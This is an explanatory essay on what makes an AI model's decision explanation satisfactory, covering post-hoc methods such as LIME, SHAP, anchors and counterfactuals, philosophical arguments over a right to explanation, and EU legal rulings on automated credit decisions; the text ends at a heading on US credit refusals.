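# What Counts as a Satisfactory Explanation of an AI Model's Decisions

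## The black-box problem and the main kinds of explanation

The black-box problem is that people can see what goes into an artificial intelligence (AI) model and what comes out, but cannot tell why a given input led to a given output. It matters most when the output determines something important for a person, such as whether a bank lends to them, which disease a doctor tests them for first, or whether an employer interviews them. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods meant to give people understandable explanations of such outputs. An explanation may still misdescribe the model, or describe it accurately but reveal almost nothing. It may also be too hard for its reader to follow, or give a person with a legitimate complaint nothing they can use.

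### What it means for a model to decide

The models discussed here are mathematical functions. Each takes numbers describing a case, such as an applicant's income, debts and years of borrowing, and returns a numerical score. A cut-off then turns the score into a decision. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the simplest versions, in which the score lies between −1 and 1 and its sign determines the decision.

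In machine learning, developers choose the general form of the function, which has many adjustable numbers called weights. Instead of writing out the function by hand, they use a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of past cases. In a neural network, the most common form, the weights are attached to the connections between layers of small computing units.

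People still choose the past cases, the inputs and the cut-off, and people choose to act on the result. "The model decided" is a sometimes convenient shorthand for a decision that an institution makes using a model. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", even if the bank could find out the reasons. He adds that a customer who asks why wants both the causes of the output and a justification, meaning reasons that would make the refusal defensible. A bank might know the cause without having a justification, for example if it traced a refusal to the applicant's postcode but had no good reason for using postcodes.

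In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) include models that score or classify people, systems that write assessments as text, and agents that carry out whole sequences of decisions. They argue that whoever runs any of these systems can use its opacity to avoid answering for their own choices.

### Where the opacity comes from

In 2016 Jenna Burrell identified three causes of opacity in machine learning, and later writers still use her list. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises them as deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between how these algorithms operate at scale and how people reason.

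The simplest reason a model can be a black box is secrecy. In the American criminal case against Eric Loomis, the judge cited a score from the COMPAS risk-assessment program in justifying a six-year prison sentence. The program's maker treats the algorithm as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how it calculated the score. The other usual defence of secrecy is that people who know the rules will game them. Cofone and Strandburg distrust both defences when the decision-maker alone gets to invoke them. They define gaming as strategic behaviour that wins people outcomes they do not deserve, so an applicant who learns that debt counts against her and pays it off is not gaming. They also point out that a lender could disclose its error rates for different groups without revealing a trade secret or helping anyone cheat. If those rates showed suspicious patterns, the lender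 would then have to justify itself or disclose more.

A system can also be opaque because its audience lacks the skill to understand it. If a lender published its entire program, most applicants would be no better informed, because reading code is a specialist skill. The program would be clear to people with that skill, and an explanation in ordinary words may be all that the others need.

Complexity is harder to deal with because it makes a model hard to understand even for the people who built it. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of AI in medicine, calls this "cognitive mismatch" because training optimises a function over a great many dimensions at once, and people do not reason that way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each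 student. Even that network had hundreds of weights, and its units depended on one another in ways that they judged hard to convey. Large modern models have millions or billions of weights. Anyone with the model file can read every weight, but the output depends on all of them together, and a single weight seldom stands for anything like "too much debt".

Even an expert who can follow each step of a model's computation may be unable to survey the whole because there are too many connections, as *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) likewise points out that someone with all of a model's weights may still fail to find the causal path behind one output. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that researchers often do not understand how training produced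 the function a model computes.

Müller grades opacity by who does not know the reasons for a decision. He calls it shallow when only the affected people do not know, standard when experts do not know either, and deep when no expert could possibly find out. The grading is useful because the remedies differ. A court order can remove shallow opacity, but ordering a developer to disclose reasons it does not have achieves little.

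Writers disagree about how far a model's complexity excuses a lack of explanation. Cofone and Strandburg think that others overstate this excuse, because a developer can disclose a good deal about even the most technically opaque model, including the nature of its training data and the main design choices. That seems right, but such disclosures describe the system in general, and an applicant could read all of them without learning why her own score was 0.9.

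### Explainability, interpretability and auditing

These three terms name attempts to answer different questions.

The aim of explainability is to tell users and affected people why a model produced a particular output. The usual means is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model.

Interpretability concerns how the model itself works. Developers can build a model to be interpretable from the start by making it simple enough for a person to follow its decision rule directly, such as a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study networks that were not designed to be readable and look for the internal parts that cause their behaviour. *Clarifying Model Transparency* (2025) gives a typical interpretability question: what general process does an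 image-recognition network use to turn raw pixels, layer by layer, into a decision about which digit a picture shows?

An auditor, who may work inside or outside the organisation, examines a system, its records or its behaviour to determine whether the system meets criteria stated in a law, a technical standard or the organisation's own policy. An audit can succeed without anybody understanding the model. For example, an auditor might compare ten thousand past decisions and establish that a lender turns down creditworthy applicants from one town twice as often as those from the next, but not know why. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a related distinction between process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation governed the design and use of its system, and outcome-based explanations,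 which cover what happened in a particular decision. Much of what an auditor reads concerns process, while the applicant mostly wants to know about the outcome.

Definitions of interpretability and explainability vary a good deal. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) draws roughly the distinction above. It calls a model interpretable if a pathologist can understand its reasoning from its own structure or output, with nothing added, and uses explainability for the evidence that accompanies an output. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is now under revision, uses transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how it made a decision, and interpretability for why. Many researchers would put the "why" under explainability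 instead. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a paper that tries to unify the methods, notes that other authors use interpretability and explainability interchangeably. It is therefore safer to check which question a document answers than to rely on the label it uses.

### How four post-hoc methods work

LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals explain one decision at a time. All four depend on the model's outputs for inputs other than the actual one, but they differ in which inputs they try and how they summarize the results.

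**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour near a single case (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). It first describes the case in elements a person can recognise, such as which words occur in an email, whatever the original model uses internally. It then makes many altered copies by switching some of those elements off, runs each copy through the original model and records the output. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the actual case and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Finally, it fits a weighted sum of the elements to these results, limiting the number of elements to keep the explanation short.

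LIME finds the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g imitates the original model f in the neighbourhood defined by the weights π, and Ω penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation. For example, when a model predicts that a patient has flu, the doctor might see sneezing and headache listed as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. An explanation that gives a number for each input's share in the output is called a feature attribution.

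**SHAP.** SHAP also produces feature attributions, but by a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the score as the result. Start from the score that the model gives when it has none of the applicant's details. Add the details one at a time and note how far each addition moves the score. The size of a move can depend on what came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For n inputs, the value of input i is

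φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the change in score when i is added to S. The values add up to the difference between the starting score and the actual one. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive attribution that adds up in this way, gives missing inputs zero, and never lowers an input's value when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present.

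The formula does not specify how to run a model with only some of its inputs. Most models need a value for every input, so the missing ones have to be filled in. Lundberg and Lee average over the values that the missing inputs might take. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several methods and favour one they call Baseline Shapley, which copies the missing values from a single reference case. According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), users commonly compare a prediction with many reference cases and average the results. Data in tables rarely offer a neutral reference point, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes, and changing it from zero to the mean or the median can fundamentally alter the attributions. Because a SHAP value is always relative to some reference, anyone who reports one should name the reference.

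An anchor is a rule that nearly always keeps the decision the same, however the other inputs change. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define a rule's precision and coverage. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the case in question. Coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. They require a precision of at least 0.95 and, among rules that meet this threshold, prefer the one with the highest coverage.

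Their basic search starts from an empty rule, which applies to everything, and tries adding each available condition. It estimates the precision of each candidate rule by generating cases that satisfy it and running them through the model. It keeps the best candidate and adds conditions in the same way until the samples show with high confidence that precision has reached the threshold. One of their test models predicted which loans on the American website Lending Club would go bad. A FICO score (a standard US credit score) of 649 or less was enough by itself to anchor a prediction of "bad loan". For one applicant with a score between 649 and 699, the anchor for "good loan" also had to include a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

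**Counterfactuals.** A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which changes to the input would have changed the decision. In the standard illustration, from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have accepted her at £45,000. To find such a statement, they hold the model's weights fixed and search for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

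where x is the actual input, y′ is the output that the applicant would like and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises straying far from the facts. The search repeats with larger and larger λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The result depends on how "near" is measured. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have produced an average predicted grade for one student in the law-school data, who had a college grade average of 2.7 and an entrance score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. After they scaled each input by its spread in the data, it returned a grade average of 2.9 and an entrance score of 34.1. The measure they suggest divides each change by that input's typical variation and adds up the results, which tends to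 produce counterfactuals that change few inputs. They recommend offering more than one counterfactual for a decision, since the nearest may involve something the applicant cannot change.

### Two lenders, one applicant

A small invented example shows what these methods produce. An applicant has high debt (D = 1) and a short credit history (H = 1), where a 0 would mean the applicant doesn't have that problem. Two lenders each compute a refusal score and refuse anyone who scores above 0.5.

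- Lender A's score is 0.1 + 0.8·D·H.
- Lender B's score is 0.1 + 0.8·max(D, H), where max takes the larger of the two.

| High debt (D) | Short history (H) | Score at A | Score at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1, lend | 0.1, lend |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1, lend | 0.9, refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1, lend | 0.9, refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9, refuse | 0.9, refuse |

Lender A refuses only people who have both problems, while Lender B refuses anyone who has at least one. Both formulas are short enough to count as interpretable models, so a reader can check any explanation against them. The applicant can't see either formula. She sees only that each lender gave her a score of 0.9 and refused her.

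The reference for the SHAP values is an applicant with D = 0 and H = 0, who scores 0.1 at both lenders. That leaves 0.8 to divide between debt and short history, which can be added in two orders. At lender A, adding debt first leaves the score at 0.1, and adding the short history then raises it to 0.9, so debt gets 0 and history gets 0.8. The other order swaps these values, so each factor averages 0.4. At lender B, whichever factor is added first raises the score to 0.9 and the other adds nothing. Each factor therefore gets 0.8 in one order and 0 in the other, which again averages 0.4, so the SHAP explanation is the same at both lenders.

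LIME's explanation depends on the width of the neighbourhood. If all four rows of the table are weighted equally, both fitted coefficients are 0.4 at each lender. As the weighting concentrates on rows close to the applicant's, both coefficients rise towards 0.8 at A and fall towards 0 at B, because removing one problem from her file changes the score completely at A and not at all at B.

To work out the anchors, suppose that the four kinds of applicant are equally common. At B, "high debt" and "short history" are each an anchor on their own, with a precision of 1 and a coverage of one half. At A, only half the applicants with high debt are refused, so the anchor needs both conditions and its coverage drops to a quarter.

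The nearest counterfactual is the one that reverses the decision by changing the fewest of the two facts. At lender A, changing either fact is enough, because with low debt or a long credit history the applicant would have scored 0.1 and got the loan. At lender B, changing only one leaves the score at 0.9, so both would have to change. If she pays off her debt and applies again with the same short history, lender A will approve her but lender B will refuse her again.

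## Deciding who the explanation is for and what it must let them do

When the refused applicant asks each lender why, a clerk could truthfully say that her score was above 0.5, an engineer could print the formula, and a manager could cite the default rate of people like her. Which of these answers is satisfactory depends on what she wants to do with it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* makes the same point with the example of a red car. A pupil in a physics class who asks why the car is red needs to hear about wavelengths of light. A police officer who was looking for a blue car with that number plate needs to hear that somebody repainted it. According to the paper, a practical explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question, leave the hearer able to act in a more informed way, and be at least roughly true. The answer "The algorithm said no" meets only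 the last of these conditions.

### What five purposes require

A developer who is debugging a model needs the actual cause of an output, because a merely plausible account can lead to the wrong repair. Suppose lender B meant to refuse only people with both problems, as lender A does, so refusing people with one problem is a fault. The SHAP values for our applicant would be 0.4 for each factor both before and after the repair. The developer has to find out that the model takes the larger of two inputs when it should multiply them, and then what in the training data led to that. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, thought that researchers were neglecting this question about training. If an image recogniser on a military robot mistakes a turtle for a weapon, the people in charge will want to know where else it will make the same mistake, and a map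 of the pixels it relied on may not help them find out.

Sheh and Monteath set a much lower standard for explanations meant to give users a comfortable experience. They suggest that when a service robot surprises someone, an explanation the person will readily accept may be better than the true one, as long as it fits the behaviour the person is likely to see. Such an explanation may be harmless with a service robot. But they also observe that recipients may be unable to tell a true account from a rationalisation, so an applicant could plan her finances around an explanation chosen for its plausibility.

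A manager who has to justify the model needs reasons to think the lender should use this rule at all. Lender A would need evidence that people with both problems default much more often than others, and a defence of the 0.5 cut-off. Lender B would need the same evidence about people with only one problem. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" only for the use of a model across everyone it affects. They divide it into an epistemic part (whether the model is reliable) and a moral part (whether its use is fair and legitimate). The moral part includes checking that the model predicts the right thing. Health costs, for example, are easy to measure but may be a poor stand-in for health needs.

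Recourse is what an affected person can change to get a different decision in future. Our applicant can learn from the counterfactuals which facts she would have to change at each lender, but she also needs to know how to change them. Huang and Grote, drawing on work by Karimi and colleagues, point out that counterfactual explanations often leave out how one input affects another. If she clears her debt by closing her only credit account, her credit history may stop growing. That wouldn't matter at A, where low debt is enough, but B would still reject her.

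If she thinks the refusal was wrong and wants it reversed, she needs the facts the lender used and enough of the rule to tell whether an error mattered. Suppose both lenders recorded her long credit history as short. At A, the mistake is why she was refused, but at B the correct entry would still have left her with 0.9, so the mistake gives her no reason to expect a different result. She also needs to know whom to ask for a human review, which the ICO counts as part of an explanation. According to Huang and Grote, one counterfactual will rarely serve for both recourse and contestability, because the characteristics a lender must not use, such as race, are mostly ones nobody can easily change. The lender also has little reason to mislead someone who wants advice on reapplying, but it may want to hide an error from someone preparing a complaint.

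A researcher might hope to learn about borrowers in general. Lender A's formula implies that debt and a short history are dangerous only in combination, while lender B's implies that either is dangerous alone. If nearly everyone in the past cases had both problems or neither, the two formulas would fit the records almost equally well. She could then understand both models perfectly and still not know which was right about borrowers. To find out, she would need the repayment records of people with exactly one problem.

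### Zednik's four questions

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) offers a framework for matching explanations to people. Zednik begins with the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be whatever the person could cite to explain an output. The same model can therefore be transparent to its engineer and opaque to a customer.

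Zednik then borrows from David Marr, whose account of explanation in cognitive science covers systems as different as human vision and a supermarket cash register. Marr distinguished three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what a system does and why that suits its environment, the algorithmic level covers how the system does it, and the implementational level covers where in the physical machinery the steps take place. Zednik assigns the four questions of what, why, how and where to the people involved with a loan-scoring system.

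| Question | What answers it | Who mainly asks | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Which outputs follow from which inputs | Bank tellers who enter the data | These entries produce a risk value of 0.794 |
| Why does it do that? | The pattern in the world that the outputs track | Staff who act on the score, applicants, past borrowers, regulators | Whether the model has linked a foreign birthplace with high risk |
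| How does it do it? | The steps and internal categories between input and output | Software developers | The model has formed a category resembling "foolhardy" |
| Where does it do it? | The hardware or place in which the steps happen | Hardware engineers, sometimes regulators and applicants | Which country's law covers the data processing |

A what-question asks for the function f from a system's inputs to its outputs, while a why-question asks which pattern among things in the world, f′, that function tracks. Zednik illustrates the difference with a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It classified the photographs correctly, but only because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. Someone could describe f exactly without noticing that f′ was about the weather.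 Zednik concludes that most of the people involved need to look at the system's environment rather than its internals.

Zednik's framework shows why an engineer's explanation may not help a regulator, but it fits applicants less well. Zednik assigns applicants the why-question, and his example of an answer is that a low income may lead to a refusal. By that standard, both lenders could tell our applicant that her debt and short credit history led to her refusal. But to choose between paying off the debt and waiting, she needs to know what scores other inputs would produce. That is a what-question, which Zednik assigns mainly to operators. A person's role is therefore only a first guess at what they need, because one applicant may ask several of the four questions during a dispute.

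### Understanding, and the comparison the asker has in mind

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the field should aim at understanding and treat explanations as one means to it. On the traditional view, scientific explanations must be true, and he thinks nobody can meet this standard for an individual decision by an opaque model. But scientists understand much of the world through idealised models that are literally false, and Páez thinks simplified models of an AI system can provide understanding in the same way. What counts as success then depends on the audience, since a doctor or parole officer who uses a model is not expected to acquire a computer scientist's expertise. He also doubts that explanation alone produces trust, since two people with the same information may reasonably differ over whether to act on it if one has more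 to lose.

The example of the two lenders gives his view some support. Suppose LIME fits a weighted sum to lender A's scores, counting all four kinds of applicant equally, and gets −0.1 + 0.4·D + 0.4·H. Every score this formula gives is wrong by 0.2, but with the cut-off at 0.5 it gets all four decisions right, and the applicant could safely plan with it. For lender B, the formula is 0.3 + 0.4·D + 0.4·H, which is wrong by the same amount and just as useful. If the lenders pass on only the two coefficients of 0.4, however, she can't tell the lenders apart. So a false explanation can be good enough for someone if its errors don't affect what that person needs to work out.

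*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller's widely cited 2019 review of work in philosophy and the social sciences, found that people who ask why something happened generally want to know why it happened instead of something else. They often leave the alternative, known as the foil, unspoken. If our applicant is comparing herself with her brother, who got a loan from lender A with the same debt but a long credit history, the right answer is her short history. If she is thinking of a friend with a short history but no debt, the right answer is her debt. Both answers are true of the same refusal, so a lender that guesses the wrong foil can be accurate and still not answer her question. Neither comparison would arise at lender B, which would have refused the brother and the friend as well.

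### Whether people have a right to an explanation

The asker's purpose sets the standard for an explanation, and *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that institutions owe the asker one. This is a moral claim, separate from what any particular statute requires. Vredenburgh uses an account of rights on which a right limits what decision-makers may do. To establish such a right, she has to show that it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably object to the burden it imposes.

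The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put one's interests to those who make the rules, plan one's conduct to meet the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Her example of someone who lacks it is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him and so can neither obey the law nor appeal.

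One objection is that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to supply. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on the score alone. Most applicants with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have understood what it meant. They would have needed the employer's reasons for thinking the test was relevant to the job.

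Vredenburgh asks institutions to outline their rules, give the main reasons for them, and say what generally brings about the results that the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. The right she defends does not include a trace of how the model reached a particular output. Her example is an Australian system that accused welfare recipients of owing money. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights, so it overestimated what seasonal workers had earned in lean periods. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without an account of their own case. For those who can't use such information alone, Vredenburgh wants free experts, similar to caseworkers.

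One sentence would be enough to outline the rule for the two lenders, but an outline of a network with millions of weights would itself be a simplified model, and possibly a misleading one. Vredenburgh accepts that this will sometimes happen. When the stakes are high and the decision harms someone or concerns an entitlement, she would forbid procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply. She would tolerate vaguer explanations when an institution is distributing benefits.

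Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, shares most of these aims but doubts that explanations can achieve them. She holds that a satisfactory explanation identifies a factor without which the decision would have been different, in enough detail for the asker's purpose. For example, a bank might tell a mortgage applicant that she would have been approved if she had a longer loan history. To judge whether that is fair, the applicant would also need to know whether the bank uses loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing or because it correlates with wealth. Taylor worries that such factors may be impossible to extract from complex models, and that there may be no reasons behind them to find, since a machine no more has reasons for its decisions than a cloud has for raining.

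The first worry seems overstated, because a counterfactual search can often find a factor that made a difference just by running the model on altered inputs. Vredenburgh wants the bank's reasons, and the bank presumably has some. Taylor allows that a system may reflect the reasons of the company that uses it, but points out that companies often keep these secret too. Such secrecy seems to be more an argument for a right to explanation than against one.

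Her point about the burden is stronger. If the right covers every institution that uses automated decisions, it requires far more disclosure than anyone has asked of bank managers or actuaries. She recommends judging systems by their outcomes instead. If a lender's decisions consistently favour the rich, that is reason enough to object, whatever the cause. She admits that it is unclear how well this approach would protect individual autonomy, and knowing a lender's overall outcomes would not help our applicant decide what to do about her debt.

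Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and deny that there is such a right in most cases. Depending on the version of the right, they find it superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than some alternative at securing the good it is meant to secure. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, because a person who receives no explanation may never discover that the decision about her was unjustified.

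John Zerilli and colleagues argue that demanding more of machines than of people is an unreasonable double standard, because human decision-making is opaque too. This is a strong objection to requiring a complete account of a network's workings, since no loan officer could give such an account of her own brain. It is a much weaker objection to Vredenburgh's right to explanation, which applies equally to human bureaucracies. She adds that explanations are easier to produce for algorithms, so the requirements for them should be at least as strict. Zednik replies that Zerilli and colleagues overlook how many different people need to understand a system, and for how many different reasons.

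### Whether a justification or a track record can replace an explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make a more radical proposal in *Justifiability and AI*, which is to ask whether an output can be justified rather than what caused it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A man who gives blood to get a free test for an infection has a motivating reason, but he lacks a good normative reason because he could have gone to his doctor without endangering anyone. Babic and colleagues argue that users of LIME and SHAP expect motivating reasons, which these methods cannot supply for a black box. In their view, people can still give normative reasons for the decision, so a model that is reliable and justifiable deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

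Their main analogy is an appeal court, where the judge asks only whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really moved the trial judge. They apply the same approach to an imaginary queue for kidneys, in which fifty white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health are all ahead of fifty Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. A Black patient in 57th place can make a strong complaint about this order without knowing anything about the model's weights.

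The argument works for decisions that look wrong on their face, but other examples from Babic and colleagues suggest that causes are harder to leave out. To show that understanding a system can destroy trust in it, they imagine a transparent and otherwise fair allocation algorithm that marks patients down for driving a red sports car. But the patients are better off knowing, and if few of them drive such cars, the results might never reveal the flaw. In another example, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and ends up refusing many more Black patients than white ones. They say that whether this undermines the hospital's justification depends on why it happened, since the white patients might really be sicker, or the staff might be failing to recognise illness in Black patients, so the justification can't be assessed without at least a partial explanation. They also acknowledge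 in a footnote that even the appeal court would take notice of evidence that the trial judge had accepted a bribe.

A sound justification may also be of little use to the person who receives it. Both lenders could justify refusing our applicant by showing that people with high debt and a short history often default. She could accept this and still not know whether paying off her debt would get her a loan.

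Other writers are content with a good track record. Alex London argues that it is a mistake to demand a good explanation for every automated recommendation in medicine, because many well-supported clinical recommendations lack one. Babic and colleagues draw on his work and point out that doctors and patients have trusted paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma likewise base trust in medical AI on the reliability of the process that produces its results. According to Huang and Grote, developers usually establish reliability by measuring a model's errors on cases that they kept out of training. If there are enough of these cases and future ones resemble them, the error rate is a good estimate of what to expect, whether or not anybody understands the model.

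A model's track record is a reasonable basis for a hospital deciding whether to adopt a diagnostic tool, but it is less help to a person disputing one result. Huang and Grote distinguish reliability, which concerns the model's overall record, from contestability, which concerns the individual decision. If 95 out of 100 loan refusals are correct, all 100 applicants can be given the same reassuring figure, including the five who should have had the loan. Lenders also have a problem that drug trials mostly avoid. They see repayments only from the people they lent to, so their track record is weakest on refusals, which are the decisions people are most likely to dispute.

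### Questions to settle first

Before judging an explanation, it helps to have answers to these questions:

- Who is asking, what do they already know, and can they get expert help?
- What do they want to do once they have the answer?
- Are they asking about one decision or about the use of the model in general?
- Which other outcome, or which other person's outcome, are they comparing it with?
- Do they want the cause of the output, the institution's reasons for relying on it, or both?
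- Which errors in the explanation would lead them to do the wrong thing?

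## What the law requires an explanation to contain

Where our applicant lives determines whether she has a right to an explanation and what it must contain. European Union (EU) law entitles her to an account of the procedure behind an automated refusal, while American federal law entitles her to a short list of reasons.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The EU's highest court set out its standard in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused the contract, worth ten euros a month, to a woman called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her too great a risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data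 "equal weighting" and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the firm had complied, although the firm had disclosed nothing more.

CK challenged the city's decision in the Vienna administrative court, which asked an expert what the firm should hand over. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different entries count as the same. To let her check this information, the firm would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She had good reason to want a check, because the operator had refused her on the basis of the assessment it used even though, according to the information she had received, her credit standing was very good.

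The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The CJEU derived this right from the purpose of the information, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. People can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

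The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement that the explanation be faithful, meaning that it accurately represents what the model did with the case. If the actual assessment of CK gave a different result from the equal-weighting assessment she was told about, the firm has to explain the difference.

The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The judges held that a company can't meet this requirement merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the computation in detail. It also can't use the system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release about the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them. A company may still include a formula. Lender A's is one short line, and our applicant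 might find it useful beside an explanation in words.

The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. But the Vienna court remains free to accept another form of explanation.

The judges did not adopt the expert's list or require that CK be able to recompute her score. They pointed out that she has a separate right to check whether her personal data are correct. That right would help if the firm had recorded her age wrongly, but it wouldn't reveal whether the firm had described its procedure truthfully. She may still need a regulator or a court to check that for her by examining the system.

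Under the ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the judges held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion.

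### The company that owes the explanation

The phone operator turned CK down, but the rating firm had to provide the explanation. The reason comes from an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA what personal data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its methods, but would not say which elements it had considered or how it had weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

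In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency that produced the score would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

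The ruling does not settle what counts as drawing strongly on a score. A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 people with low scores clearly does so, but a bank that refuses 60 of them after an officer has read each file might not. This uncertainty does not affect our two lenders, since each computes its own score and applies a fixed cut-off, so each would itself owe the applicant the explanation.

### The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act

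A newer EU law, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, avoids much of this argument. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of how it assessed her creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that the right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, a much lower threshold than the GDPR's "based solely on automated processing". The lender therefore owes an explanation even if an officer approves each refusal. It also owes one if it bought the score from an agency, so it will have to get enough information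 from the agency to explain the assessment.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, which is the organisation using the system, must provide the explanation. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

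It is unclear when people can start relying on Article 86. The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed most of them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III are postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it kept its original date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a deployer could argue that there are no high-risk systems yet for Article 86 to apply to.

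The date may not matter for our applicant. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski argues that Article 18(8) takes precedence over it in credit scoring. The date would matter more to someone whom an automated system rejects for a job, because they cannot rely on that lending law.

### Credit refusals in the United States

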